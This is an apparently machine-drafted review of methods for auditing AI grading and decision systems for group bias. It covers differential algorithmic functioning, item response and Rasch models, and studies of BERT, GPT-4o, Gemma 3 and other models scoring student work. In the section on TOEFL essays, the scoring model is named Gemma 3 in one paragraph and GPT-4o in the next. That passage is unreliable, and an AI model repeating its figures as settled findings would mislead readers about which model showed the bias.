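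Retentions are rare in these data. *Evaluating Intersectional Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making Using Intersectional Differential Algorithmic Functioning* (Suk and Han, 2024), a follow-up analysis of the same survey, reports an average estimated retention probability of 0.039. That analysis includes 7,018 white children and only 1,333 black children, and this imbalance further reduces the power to detect DAF by race. The simulation cannot rule out low power from rare retentions, since it varied the type of DAF and the scale of W but not how rare the decisions were.

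At a threshold of 0.45, the two groups' plotted curves mostly coincide, which gives the conclusion some support. However, the curves show the probability of retention, and when an algorithm retains hardly anyone, both are close to zero for most children. Suk and Han do note a gap for race and poverty at the lowest scores, where retention is most likely.

The available evidence therefore doesn't show whether the DAF disappeared or only became undetectable. An odds ratio with a confidence interval at each threshold would help settle this. An auditor could also take random subsamples of the decisions at the 0.25 threshold, each small enough to contain only as many retentions as the full data have at 0.45. If the results are usually not significant in these subsamples either, the lack of significant results at 0.45 is weak evidence of fairness.

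### Who decides what counts as justified

The result of a DAF test depends on what goes into W. Suk and Han chose test scores because schools often base retention on them. They also describe a second tradition, in which teachers decide, and mention developmental immaturity as a usual reason for retention. Under that approach, teachers' ratings of self-control might belong in W. If boys receive lower ratings than girls with equal test scores, adding the ratings could remove some or all of the DAF for gender, but the test would then not flag differences in retention caused by bias in the ratings.

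When subject knowledge is limited, Suk and Han allow researchers to look for candidate variables in the data, for example by checking how much each one improves the model's accuracy. This is risky because a variable, perhaps family income, can predict past retentions well without being a good reason for them. A developer who is free to add variables to W can often make DAF disappear by including enough proxies for the group. Iritie and Lenders likewise warn against letting a system's developers choose the fairness definition.

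In the 2024 paper, Suk and Han recommend that various stakeholders help judge whether W is valid and reliable. It also helps if an institution has settled the criterion beforehand. When they audited an algorithm that recommends students in Colombia for cash payments tied to schooling, they used SISBEN as the criterion, the poverty index the country already uses to identify beneficiaries of social programmes. A school can similarly write down what should determine retention before anyone sees the audit results. It also has to check W for bias, since unfair kindergarten tests would distort every comparison.

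As with DIF, a significant result does not identify the cause, even when W is well chosen. In the retention algorithm, DAF for gender could come from the gender variable or from any other covariate that differs between boys and girls.

### Groups defined by two attributes

Testing one attribute at a time can miss a disadvantage that affects only people with a certain combination of attributes, such as black girls. Suk and Han's 2024 paper therefore defines interactive DAF, which occurs when the gap for one attribute depends on another attribute among people with the same W.

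Comparing the Colombian algorithm's recommendations by sex or age alone understates how far behind older girls were. The algorithm recommended 59.4% of girls who were older than usual for their grade, compared with 73.9% of other girls, 75.3% of older boys and 74.7% of other boys. Older girls were therefore about 15 percentage points behind each of the other groups, but the overall gap, calculated from the group sizes, was only about 4 points between boys and girls and about 6 between older and other students. After matching on the poverty index, the four groups had similar chances of being recommended among the poorest students, but older girls fell further behind as the index rose.

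Suk and Han test for interactive DAF by adding products of the attributes to the logistic regression. They also propose a regularised version, which shrinks unneeded group terms to zero and takes any remaining term as evidence of DAF. With 500 people in each of four groups, the ordinary version detected interactive DAF in 80% of simulations and the regularised version in 44–48%. With 1,000 per group, the rates rose to 98% for the ordinary version and 78–83% for the regularised one.

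For the retention algorithm, the researchers compared black and white boys and girls at thresholds from 0.20 to 0.30. They found DAF at every threshold. They found interactive DAF at some thresholds with regularised regression, but at none with ordinary regression. The smallest group, black girls, had 663 members.

### Searching for groups nobody named

All these tests require the auditor to choose the groups in advance. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) adapts a psychometric method that searches for them. In its main example, a machine scores essays, and the method looks for groups of students for whom the machine's errors differ.

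FairTree can examine age, for example, by sorting the essays by the writer's age, subtracting the average error from each of the machine's errors, and keeping a running total of the results. The total stays near zero if the errors are unrelated to age. If the machine scores younger writers too low, the total moves away from zero and then returns. After scaling, a maximum distance from zero of more than 1.358 is significant at the 5% level. FairTree splits the essays at that point and repeats the search within each part, correcting for the number of attributes it examines. A second search on squared errors finds groups that the machine scores less consistently, even if their average score is right.

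Debelak simulated datasets of 800 essays in which the machine penalised only boys who wrote on one of two topics, by 0.35 points on a four-point scale. FairTree detected the penalty in all 200 datasets. Differences affecting small groups were harder to detect. With 500 essays and a difference of 0.25 points, FairTree detected the problem in 91% of datasets when the affected group had 100 members but in 32% when it had 50. Correlated attributes made the cause harder to identify. When the machine penalised a topic that one gender chose more often, FairTree always detected a problem but correctly identified the cause in only 66% of datasets.

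FairTree measures differences in accuracy, so it needs a correct score for each essay. DAF instead measures differences between people with the same W. An auditor without correct scores could apply FairTree's search to the residuals from the residual-based DAF test, although neither paper tries this.

### Correcting a classifier with DIF

Other researchers use DIF to make a classifier fairer. Minatel, Parmezan and colleagues (2025), in *A DIF-Driven Threshold Tuning Method for Improving Group Fairness*, propose DIF-PP, which adjusts a model's decision threshold after training. They compared it with three other methods on 15 datasets and six types of classifier, and report that it gave the best balance between group fairness and predictive performance. Both measures matter because a threshold so high that the algorithm retains nobody would eliminate every gap between groups. The same researchers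 had earlier used DIF to choose between trained models, in *Fairness-aware model selection using differential item functioning* (2023). *DIF-SR* uses it to reweight the training data.

A developer could also set a separate threshold for each group. Suk and Han doubt that this suits DAF, because the decision would then depend openly on group membership, and the people affected might consider the process less fair.

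### What an auditor needs in order to test an LLM

The retention algorithm was a random forest and not an LLM, so the study provides no evidence about how LLMs treat children. The tests themselves do carry over, because they need only D, W and G for each learner and no access to the model's internals. For an LLM, the auditor has to supply:

- **Decisions in a fixed form**, from one model version and one prompt. If the LLM gives a rating instead of a yes or no, the auditor needs a cut-off, and should report several because DAF can depend on it.
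- **A value of W for every learner**, from a source other than the LLM and chosen before the audit.
- **Each learner's group**, taken from school records even if the LLM never sees it.
- **Enough cases of the rarer decision.** If an LLM retains 4% of 1,000 learners in two equal groups, a simple test has only about a 23% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 1.49. Raising the chance to 80% takes about 5,300 learners.

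The auditor can reduce that number by including more low-scoring learners, who could realistically be retained. This does not bias the comparison as long as the auditor selects learners only by W, because DAF compares learners with the same W.

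## Machine scores of spoken English tested with item response models

Suk and Han's tests need a matching score that the auditor can observe. Item response models instead estimate each person's latent trait and each question's properties from a whole set of answers. Kwako, Wan and colleagues (2022), in *Using Item Response Theory to Measure Gender and Racial Bias*, used such a model to check BERT's scoring of children's spoken English. BERT is a language model from 2018 that needs training on scored examples before it can grade. It is much weaker than the LLMs of 2026, so the results are out of date, but the method works for any scorer.

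### Difficulty and discrimination

The two-parameter model gives the probability of a correct answer as

P(Y = 1 | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

The difficulty, b, is the ability at which a person has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The discrimination, a, sets how steeply the chance rises around that point. On a question with b = 0.5, a person with ability θ = 1.5 has a 73% chance if a is 1 and an 88% chance if a is 2. For a person with θ = −0.5, the chances are 27% and 12%, so a higher discrimination separates the two people more sharply.

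The log-odds of a correct answer are a(θ − b), a straight line in θ. If two groups differ only in b, their lines are parallel and the DIF is uniform, while a difference in a makes it nonuniform. Software often writes the line as aθ + d, where the intercept d = −ab is the log-odds at θ = 0, so a higher intercept means an easier question.

For a question with scores of 0, 1 or 2, the graded version of the model has one discrimination and two difficulties, one for reaching at least 1 and one for reaching 2. When a machine gives the score, these parameters describe the question and the scorer together. A machine that is too harsh on girls raises both difficulties for girls. If it scores girls' answers more erratically, their curve becomes flatter and a falls. (The 2022 paper has a rising in this case, which looks like a slip.)

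### Putting two groups on one scale

θ has no natural zero. Adding 1 to everyone's ability and to every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so software often sets the average ability in each group to zero. Any real difference in average ability then turns up in the difficulties. Suppose the focal group is on average 0.5 below the reference group. A fair question with a difficulty of 0.2 in the reference group will have a difficulty of 0.7 in the focal group.

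Anchors solve this problem. If the auditor has several questions that are believably free of DIF, and all of them are about 0.5 more difficult in the focal group, the auditor subtracts 0.5 from every focal difficulty. A question under study with difficulties of 0.3 and 1.1 then has a remaining difference of 0.3. The Wald test compares this difference with its standard error. If each difficulty has a standard error of 0.1, and the anchors' own uncertainty is small enough to ignore,

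χ² = (1.1 − 0.3 − 0.5)² / (0.1² + 0.1²) = 4.5,

which is significant at the 5% level. To test two difficulties at once, the Wald test uses their covariance matrix and has two degrees of freedom.

In practice, the anchor items set both the zero and the unit of the scale. The test cannot detect a bias shared by every item, including the anchors, because that bias becomes part of the correction.

### One question with five-second answers

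The speech came from ELPA21, an English proficiency test shared by seven US state education agencies. Kwako and colleagues chose one question for second- and third-graders, scored from 0 to 2. The median answer lasted 4.8 seconds. Google's speech recognition turned the recordings into text, and BERT scored the text. The researchers excluded 642 answers with blank transcripts, some from children who had whispered, and kept 9,505. The analysis therefore could not show whether such recognition failures affected some groups more than others.

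BERT's scores matched the human scores on 89% of the answers outside its training data, but this agreement is less impressive because 77% of all answers had a score of 2. Boys and Spanish speakers were the reference groups. The researchers compared the discrimination and difficulties for each focal group with those for its reference group, which gave the following p-values for the machine's scores.

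| Focal group | Discrimination | Difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Girls | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Persian speakers | 0.95 | 0.010 |
| Ukrainian speakers | 0.026 | 0.51 |
| Arabic speakers | 0.024 | 0.34 |
| Vietnamese speakers | 0.32 | 0.0025 |
| Chinese speakers | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Russian speakers | 0.17 | 0.033 |

None of the 14 tests was significant after correction for the false discovery rate, and Kwako and colleagues report the same for the human scores. But five of the p-values are below 0.05, where chance would produce fewer than one on average. The null result depends on an unusually strict correction. The smallest p-value, for Vietnamese speakers, had to be below 0.0018 (0.025/14) to be significant. Under the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at the usual 5% level, the threshold would have been 0.0036 (0.05/14), and the result would have been significant. The paper doesn't report the direction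 of the differences or the anchors, so readers cannot tell whether Vietnamese speakers gained or lost.

Another reason for caution is that the analysis apparently included the 80% of answers that BERT had trained on. BERT's scores for those answers probably followed the human scores more closely than its scores for new students would. The researchers declined to draw general conclusions, and they expected more bias with longer answers and older students.

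### Longer answers and older students

Kwako, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Does BERT Exacerbate Gender or L1 Biases in Automated English Speaking Assessment?*, tested this on 15,000 students from the same programme, 8,377 in grades 2–3 and 6,623 in grades 9–12. Each grade band had a short, a medium and a long speaking question, and average answer lengths ranged from 6 to 37 seconds. The researchers trained a separate BERT model for each of the six questions, using half of the answers. They compared girls with boys, and students from nine first-language groups with Spanish speakers.

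This time the item response model supplied only the matching variable. It estimated each student's proficiency from the listening, reading and writing questions, so bias in the speaking scores could not affect the estimate. The researchers then sorted the students into ten bands and averaged the score gaps across them, weighting each band by its number of focal-group students, as for the 11.6-point gap in the mathematics placement. They divided this average by the standard deviation of the scores to get an effect size, z. Values below 0.17 count as weak DIF and values of 0.25 or more as strong.

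In grades 9–12, the human scores showed moderate DIF by first language, with an average absolute z of 0.196. BERT's average was 0.025 higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.011 to 0.039. Among the individual questions, only the long one for older students had a significant increase, which was 0.032. No single language group had a significant difference between human and machine scores. DIF by gender was weak, as was DIF by first language among the younger students.

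The expectation about length and age held for both human and BERT scores. Among older students, human scores on the long question had 0.184 more DIF by language than those on the short one, so the earlier study's five-second question looks like an easy case. The direction of the DIF also changed with age. Compared with Spanish speakers of equal proficiency in the other skills, speakers of Marshallese and Mayan languages did worse in grades 2–3, while nearly every group did better in grades 9–12.

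An average of absolute differences is positive even without DIF, because chance differences in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. A rough estimate from the group sizes is that chance alone would give about 0.05 for the older students, so most of the 0.196 must reflect real differences. These are not necessarily scoring bias, since students who read and write English equally well may not speak it equally well.

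That explanation applies equally to the humans and to BERT, since they scored the same answers. The difference between them is therefore more informative than either figure alone. It is small, as BERT increased the DIF by only about an eighth. One would expect a close match from a model that learned from human scores.

BERT received only transcripts, so it had no access to accents, yet its scores showed at least as much DIF as the human scores. Kwako and colleagues conclude that BERT could not have given identical transcripts different scores because of the students' group. However, the transcripts were less accurate for some groups. In grades 9–12, Amazon's speech recognition had a word error rate of 26% for Vietnamese speakers and 9% for Arabic speakers. The researchers consider this difference an unlikely cause of the DIF because human and machine scores were so similar in every group.

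The summary figure uses absolute values, so it doesn't show direction. If human scores favoured a group by 0.2 and machine scores penalised it by 0.2, the two would appear equal. The results for individual groups make a large reversal unlikely here, but comparing signed values would be safer.

### The same answers scored twice

The R package aiDIF (2026) makes a signed comparison between human and machine scores, item by item. Its manual, Hait (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning for AI-Scored Assessments*, defines the scoring bias of an item from the four intercepts:

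scoring bias = (machine − human, focal) − (machine − human, reference).

Each bracket is the change in the item's intercept when a machine replaces the human scorers. Rearranging the four terms gives the DIF in the machine scores minus the DIF in the human scores.

The following intercepts are invented. Each speaking task is scored 0 or 1, the discrimination is 1 throughout, and all four sets of intercepts are on the same scale.

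| Task | Human: reference / focal | Machine: reference / focal | Shift: reference / focal | Scoring bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe a picture | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.4 / 0.4 | −0.1 / −0.1 | 0 |
| Retell a story | 0.2 / −0.2 | 0.1 / −0.3 | −0.1 / −0.1 | 0 |
| Give an opinion | 0.0 / 0.0 | −0.1 / −0.5 | −0.1 / −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Explain a rule | 0.3 / −0.1 | 0.2 / 0.2 | −0.1 / 0.3 | 0.4 |

On the picture task, the machine is slightly stricter with everyone, so there is no bias between groups. On the story task, focal students are 0.4 log-odds behind equally able reference students in both the human and machine scores, so the gap cancels out and the scoring bias is zero. On the opinion task, the machine introduces a gap. A focal student at θ = 0 has a 50% chance of getting the point from a human and 38% from the machine, while a reference student's chance falls only from 50% to 48%. On the last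 task, the machine removes a gap found in the human scores, so the scoring bias is as large as on the opinion task but has the opposite sign.

A scoring bias of zero thus means that the machine adds nothing to whatever bias the human scores contain. A school about to replace human markers needs to know this, but it should also look at the DIF under each kind of scoring. aiDIF reports both and labels each item. If the gaps were statistically significant, it would label the opinion task "introduced" and the rule task "masked". "Masked" is a questionable word when the machine may have corrected a human bias. Hait also cautions that an item's label can change by chance, because the labels come from comparing two significance tests.

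The scoring bias needs a separate test. Suppose each intercept in the table has a standard error of 0.12. If the humans and the machine had scored different students, the variance of the scoring bias would be the sum of four variances, 4 × 0.12² = 0.058. The standard error would be 0.24 and the opinion task's z would be −1.67, which is not significant.

When humans and the machine score the same answers, an unusually strong or weak sample of students shifts both intercepts in the same direction, and much of this error cancels out. The correct variance therefore subtracts twice the covariance between the human and machine intercepts in each group. With a correlation of 0.7, the standard error falls to 0.13 and z becomes −3.0. In April 2026, aiDIF's *scoring_bias_test* (2026) used only the formula for independent samples, which makes real bias harder to detect in paired data. The October version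 estimates the covariance by resampling the students and refitting both models, 200 times by default.

The problem of the missing zero also returns with real data. Analysing two groups under two kinds of scoring produces four scales, and their arbitrary zeros add the same constant to every item's scoring bias. The package can estimate this constant from the bulk of the items and subtract it, assuming that most items have no scoring bias.

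The correction matters even if the machine is fair. Suppose machine scoring lowers an item's discrimination, a, from 1 to 0.8, and the focal group's average ability is 0.5 higher than the reference group's. If each group's ability is measured from its own average, the item's intercept is d + 0.5a in the focal group and d in the reference group. The lower discrimination therefore reduces the focal group's intercept by 0.1 and leaves the reference group's unchanged. In Hait's simulations with these values, the uncorrected test flagged a nonexistent bias about 16% of the time instead of the intended 5%, while the corrected test kept to 5%.

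So far, the evidence for the scoring-bias test comes from simulations. The package's introductory example has six items, with bias added to the third. Hait also provides a cross-check against robustDIF, an R package that implements the same method of estimating DIF within one set of scores. Agreement between the two packages confirms that aiDIF calculates ordinary DIF correctly, but it does not test the new comparison between human and machine scores. The ELPA21 data would be suitable for testing that comparison because they include human and machine scores for the same answers and a full test from which to choose anchors.

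### Severity as a separate term

aiDIF compares one machine with one set of human scores. When several graders mark the same work, the many-facet Rasch model gives each of them a severity. It extends the Rasch model, in which all items have the same discrimination. For learner n, task i and grader j, the log-odds of a mark of k rather than k − 1 are

ln(P(k) / P(k−1)) = θₙ − δᵢ − αⱼ − τₖ.

Here δ is the difficulty of the task, α the severity of the grader, and τ the extra difficulty of moving up to mark k. A grader with a severity of 0.5 multiplies every learner's odds of the higher mark by exp(−0.5), or 0.61, compared with a grader whose severity is 0.

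Severity alone is not DIF because it affects all learners equally. A rater-by-group term turns the model into a test of the grader:

ln(P(k) / P(k−1)) = θₙ − δᵢ − αⱼ − βⱼg − τₖ.

The auditor sets β to zero for the reference group, such as first-language writers, then estimates β for second-language writers and tests whether it differs from zero. If an LLM has a β of 0.3, a second-language writer's odds of the higher mark are 0.74 times those of an equally good first-language writer. Like any matching variable, θ should be estimated from a source other than the LLM, such as human marks for the same essays.

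Psychometricians have long applied this test to human graders, calling it differential rater functioning. *Differential Rater Functioning* (Engelhard, 2008) describes an analysis of the 1999 AP English Literature exam, which American students take for college credit. The analysis flagged 18 raters for possible differences by student gender. The overall statistics for one of them, Rater 108, looked normal, but this rater's marks averaged 5.33 for male students, where the model predicted 4.56, and 4.83 for female students, where it predicted 5.13. Of the 9 male students, 8 received marks above the prediction, but only 13 of the 23 female students received marks below it. Engelhard therefore advises examining a rater's individual marks and being cautious about routine adjustments.

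### What recent studies of LLM graders include

Most recent studies that fit this model to LLMs estimate severity but include no term for learner groups. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 LLMs grade 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam. The most lenient and most severe LLMs were 219 points apart on a scale of 0 to 1,000, even though each LLM's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56. A school that chose a grader by its correlation would miss this difference. Sunkavalli could not add a term for learner groups because neither the ENEM essays nor a second set of 1,400 English essays came with demographic data.

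Jiao, Song and Lee (2025), in *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model*, compared ten LLMs with two human raters on 120 pieces of writing by 30 American college students learning Chinese. Their model has no group term either, and 30 students would be too few to estimate one reliably. The 2026 journal version, *Evaluating Rater Effects of Large Language Models in Automated Essay Scoring*, cautions in its abstract against ranking the LLMs on such a small sample. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted a many-facet Rasch model to 17 LLMs' ratings of machine-written news summaries, so there were no learners to group. Research on human raters often leaves out a group term too. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that such models typically assume a rater is equally severe with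 everyone, which may be unrealistic.

*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) does include a rater-by-group term, but the groups are those discussed in social media comments, not groups of learners. Nine LLMs rated 5,990 comments for hatefulness, and the model had a term for each pairing of an LLM with one of 14 identity groups. Human ratings had already fixed each comment's position on the scale. Of the 126 terms, 82 were significant, far more than chance would produce. All nine LLMs were more likely to rate comments about Muslims as hateful than the human scale predicted. As with aiDIF, these terms measure departures from human judgement, so they would not detect a bias that humans and LLMs share.

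The same design would work for a grader if essays replaced the comments and the writer's group replaced the group that a comment is about. Sunkavalli found that on two of four sets of English essays, the LLMs were harsher relative to human raters on strong essays than on weak ones. The third set showed no such pattern, and the fourth showed the reverse. If one group has more strong writers, part of this pattern would appear as a group effect in a model with a single severity for each grader. The auditor should therefore let severity vary with θ as well as with group, and check whether β is still different from zero.

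## GPT-4o's essay scores compared at equal human scores

An auditor who has no separate measure of ability can match students on the scores that human raters gave the same work. Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025) did this for GPT-4o's essay scores in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*. They also tested whether GPT-4o can infer a student's gender and first language from an essay. If it can, removing names and group labels gives little protection against bias.

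The essays came from PERSUADE 2.0, a public collection of over 25,000 argumentative essays by US students in grades 6 to 12. Trained raters had scored each one from 1 to 6. Yang and colleagues used 5,592 essays on six topics, 561 of them by non-native speakers of English. GPT-4o scored the essays in one session and guessed the writers' gender and first-language background in two others, so its guesses were not in its context when it scored. The researchers ran each task with five differently worded prompts, then took the majority guess and the average score.

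### Four measures of bias

Write S for GPT-4o's score and H for the human score. The study uses four measures:

| Measure | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Overall score accuracy | How much of the variance between S and H the student's group explains |
| Overall score difference | Whether S is too high or too low for one group compared with the other |
| Conditional score difference | The same, after accounting for H |
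| Mean absolute error difference | Whether the errors are larger for one group, ignoring their direction |

The conditional score difference is the one that works like DIF. It looks for a value of H at which

E(S | H, G = g) ≠ E(S | H, G = g′),

where E is the average. The human score is the matching variable, and an average score takes the place of the probability of a correct answer.

The overall difference can mislead in the same way as impact. Suppose a model gives every essay a 3. Weak writers then score higher than they did with human raters and strong writers score lower, so a group with more weak writers appears to be favoured. The conditional difference is zero, because students with equal human scores all receive the same machine score.

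### What GPT-4o guessed and how it scored

GPT-4o gave a definite guess about first language for 99% of the essays, but about gender for only 8%. On average over the six topics, 82% of these language guesses and 92% of the gender guesses were right. Always answering "native" would have been right about language 92% of the time. On one topic, about 190 of GPT-4o's definite language guesses were wrong but only 37 of the writers were non-native, so most of those errors were native speakers taken for non-native ones.

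The bias measures were then calculated separately for essays where the guess was right and for the rest. For first language, the conditional score difference was 0.093 where the guess was right and not significant where it was wrong. For gender, it was not significant in either case. On the distance-learning topic, however, which supplied two thirds of the non-native writers, a conditional difference by first language appeared both where the guess was right (0.093) and where it was wrong (0.051).

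Yang and colleagues give no unit for these figures, but they are probably shares of variance rather than points on the six-point scale. Among essays where the guess was right, their regression gives a gap of 0.42 points between the groups' average errors, while the overall score difference is 0.055. These two figures are consistent if group membership explains 5.5% of the variance in the errors. On this reading, 0.093 means that group membership explains about 9% of the variance after accounting for the human score.

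The regression predicts GPT-4o's error from the writer's background, whether the guess was right, and the interaction of the two. The interaction is 0.502 (standard error 0.074). Yang and colleagues conclude that scoring errors for non-native writers increase when GPT-4o correctly identifies them. But the regression omits the human score, so 0.502 is not an estimate of DIF. It also omits the topic, and the results differ greatly between topics. The last column below shows the gap between non-native and native writers where the guess was right, calculated by adding the relevant coefficients.

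| Topic | Non-native writers | Interaction | Gap in average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer projects | 26 | 0.338 (not significant) | −0.21 |
| Mandatory extracurricular activities | 60 | −0.490 | −0.19 |
| Cell phones at school | 32 | 0.662 | 0.37 |
| Grades for extracurricular activities | 37 | 0.080 (not significant) | −0.03 |
| Community service | 32 | 0.612 | 0.23 |
| Distance learning | 374 | 0.720 | 0.24 |
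| All topics | 561 | 0.502 | 0.42 |

The gap for all topics together is larger than the gap for any single topic. This can happen because most non-native writers wrote about distance learning, where the average error was high for native writers too. The pooled figure therefore mixes an effect of topic with an effect of first language. The average of the six gaps, weighted by the number of non-native writers, is only about 0.16 points. The results for five of the six topics are unreliable because so few non-native writers wrote about them.

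### Whether non-native writers gained or lost

The paper does not establish that the positive gap put correctly identified non-native writers at a disadvantage. Some average errors in the regression are negative, so the errors are signed, but Yang and colleagues do not say whether they subtracted the human score from the machine score or the reverse. These writers may therefore have received scores that were too high or too low compared with those of native writers.

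An analysis of the same collection by two ETS researchers, published as *Examining the Responsible Use of Zero-Shot AI Approaches to Scoring Essays* (Johnson and Zhang, 2024), suggests that GPT-4o's scores were too low. The Hechinger Report, drawing on a draft, reported that GPT-4o scored 13,121 essays and gave a 3 to 1,221 that humans had given a 5. If GPT-4o was equally strict in Yang and colleagues' later study, the positive average errors there must be human minus machine scores, and non-native writers lost points. But the ETS prompt was zero-shot, meaning it contained no scored examples, while Yang and colleagues supplied three, which could have changed how strictly GPT-4o scored.

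Johnson and Zhang also found that GPT-4o took more points off essays by Asian American students than off other students' essays. FutureEd reports that they considered the extra penalty fairly small but too large to ignore, and did not know its cause. The penalty could be impact rather than DIF, because a model that mostly marks down the best essays takes more points on average from a group with more high scores.

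### Whether recognising the writer causes the bias

The conditional difference was larger where GPT-4o had guessed correctly, but this cannot show that GPT-4o recognises non-native writers and scores them differently for that reason. A correct guess means that a native writer's essay looked native, or that a non-native writer's essay looked non-native. Splitting by correct guesses therefore selects the essays whose language differs most between the groups, and these differences could affect the score directly.

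The coefficients for distance learning make this clearer when they are arranged by what GPT-4o guessed. These are the average errors, in points:

| Writer | Guess: native | Guess: non-native |
|---|---|---|
| Native | 0.69 | 1.08 |
| Non-native | 0.60 | 0.93 |

The error is 0.3 to 0.4 points higher for essays that GPT-4o guessed were by non-native writers, whether or not they were. Among essays with the same guess, those by non-native writers have slightly lower errors than those by native writers. So on this topic, the error depends more on how the essay reads than on the writer's actual background.

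One would expect this pattern if GPT-4o forms an impression of the writer that influences the score. One would also expect it if GPT-4o forms no such impression, and a missing article or an unusual preposition affects both the guess and the score. For a school, the distinction matters mainly for choosing a remedy, because an instruction to disregard the writer's background might help in the first case but would probably do little in the second.

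Either mechanism can produce DIF, because non-native writers are more likely to write this way. To measure DIF, an auditor should compare all native with all non-native writers at equal human scores, without splitting them by the guess. Yang and colleagues report the bias measures only for the two subsets.

A better test of recognition keeps the essay the same and changes only what the model is told about the student. Warr did this with ChatGPT 3.5, an earlier model. According to the review *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), identical writing samples tended to receive lower scores when the student's profile mentioned a low-income background or an under-performing public school. The order of the prompts within a conversation also affected the scores. This experiment shows that a stated background can influence a score, but not that a model infers the background from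 an essay and then uses it.

### Human scores as the matching variable

The conditional score difference treats the human score as correct, but the raters read the same dialect and errors as the model and may be biased too. If they share the model's bias, there will be no gap between groups at equal human scores. A gap can also appear when only the raters are biased. Suppose they take half a point off essays in African American English for reasons unrelated to the rubric. These essays are then better than others with the same human score, so a fair model will score them higher and seem to favour their writers.

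Anti-bias training may not remove all bias from human scores. The Learning Agency's *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores* describes human ratings in which Asian and Pacific Islander students scored slightly higher than Black students, although the raters had received such training. The difference may reflect unequal schooling as well as any remaining bias, and the scores alone are not enough to separate the two.

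An auditor can reduce the problem by matching on something other than the essay, as Kwako and colleagues did when they used listening, reading and writing questions to judge spoken answers. Comparing paired human and machine item parameters measures only what the machine adds to any bias in the human scores.

Coarse human scores are a further difficulty in the largest recent study of this kind, *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026). Gayed trained Gemma 3, an open-weight Google model, on 480 scored essays. The model then scored 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for university applicants, including 1,100 by speakers of each of 11 first languages. The public data give only a low, medium or high band for each essay, so Gayed compared the model's scores within these bands.

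In every band of human scores, GPT-4o scored speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish higher than speakers of Japanese, Korean and Chinese, by 0.21, 0.33 and 0.30 points on a five-point scale. Among essays that humans had placed in the low band, GPT-4o put 52% of those by speakers of the European languages in a higher band, compared with 34% of those by speakers of the East Asian languages.

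The make-up of the training essays does not explain these gaps. Korean and Spanish speakers had written almost the same number (56 and 52), yet the model scored Korean speakers below the average for their band and Spanish speakers above it. Gayed leaves open whether the model reacts to features of the writing that the rubric does not cover or whether the European writers really were better within each band.

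A rough calculation, not part of the study, suggests that the second explanation accounts for only part of the gap. If the human scores in each regional group follow a bell curve that matches the group's shares of low, medium and high essays, the European writers would be better by about 0.02 points within the low band, 0.09 within the medium band and 0.1 to 0.2 within the high band. Random error in the human scores would increase these figures somewhat, just as measurement error in the placement exam can inflate the odds ratio. Most of the gap in the low band would still need another explanation.

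The study of Gemma 3, which is newer than GPT-4o, is not a replication of the earlier study because the model, essays and training all differ. Gayed also did not ask the model to guess who the writers were. The GPT-4o results are now historical, and a school would need to repeat the audit on the model it uses.

### Agreement with human raters when the LLM codes a conversation

Human judgements can also serve as the standard when the model assigns a category instead of a score. In *Automated Coding of Communication Data Using ChatGPT*, Hao, Cui and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o classify 8,479 chat messages that teams of four wrote while solving problems together. The five categories included sharing information and acknowledging a partner's idea. The 431 participants came from the research recruitment website Prolific, so they were not a sample of school students.

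The researchers set Y = 1 if GPT-4o and an expert rater chose the same category, and fitted a logistic regression with a term for the participant's group. Because each person wrote many messages, they added random effects for the person and the team, which is another way to avoid treating related decisions as independent. Gender had no significant effect (−0.056 log-odds, standard error 0.062), and neither did race across the three tasks as a whole.

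On the negotiation task, however, agreement was significantly lower for Black than for white participants. The table shows Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance.

| Participants, negotiation task | Two human raters | GPT-4o and the expert rater |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.488 | 0.605 |
| Black | 0.466 | 0.435 |
| Hispanic | 0.405 | 0.572 |
| Asian | 0.634 | 0.476 |

Hao and colleagues argue that this is not a bias against Black participants, because GPT-4o agreed with the expert about as well as a second human did for Black participants and unusually well for white participants. That explains the gap, but the groups' kappas still differ by 0.17 when GPT-4o replaces the second human rater, compared with 0.02 when both raters are human. DIF compares groups, so better results for one group count as much as worse results for the other.

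For Asian participants, the drop from 0.634 to 0.476 is significant (p = 0.020). The researchers attribute it to limited statistical power in a small sample, but low power usually hides differences instead of producing significant ones. Chance is a better explanation, because the researchers compared human and machine agreement by race 16 times without correcting for the number of tests, and no p-value was below 0.013.

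Equal agreement would not rule out DIF. GPT-4o could be wrong equally often for two groups but miss signs of cooperation in one and overstate them in the other. If a school built a collaboration score from the categories, the first group would lose marks and the second would gain them. Testing for this requires comparing the groups separately on each category, and Hao and colleagues had too few messages from the smaller groups to do so.

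### Keeping the content and changing the dialect

An auditor can avoid relying on human scores by writing the same content in two ways. For *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote good answers to 60 questions in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They rewrote each answer with grammar errors, in informal language, and with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. Two open-weight models, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, graded all the versions from 1 to 10, with instructions not to penalise grammar, style or non-standard English.

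Non-native phrasing still lowered the essay scores by an average of 1.35 points with Llama and 0.90 with Qwen. Informal language lowered them by 1.90 points with Llama and 1.20 with Qwen. In mathematics and programming, only one of 12 comparisons was significant: non-native phrasing lowered mathematics scores by 0.40 points with Qwen.

The models received no information about the writers, so the wording alone changed the scores, though the models might have inferred a background from it. There were only 20 essay questions, and a rewritten essay may lose some of its clarity along with its style. In mathematics, a correct answer stays correct however it is worded, which may be why the penalties were so small.

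Speech allows tighter control, because speakers with different accents can read the same words. *Accent bias* (Schlosser, 2026) describes a University of Washington study in which everyone read from one script. Google's and OpenAI's models gave the Chinese and Nigerian speakers lower scores than the American and British speakers.

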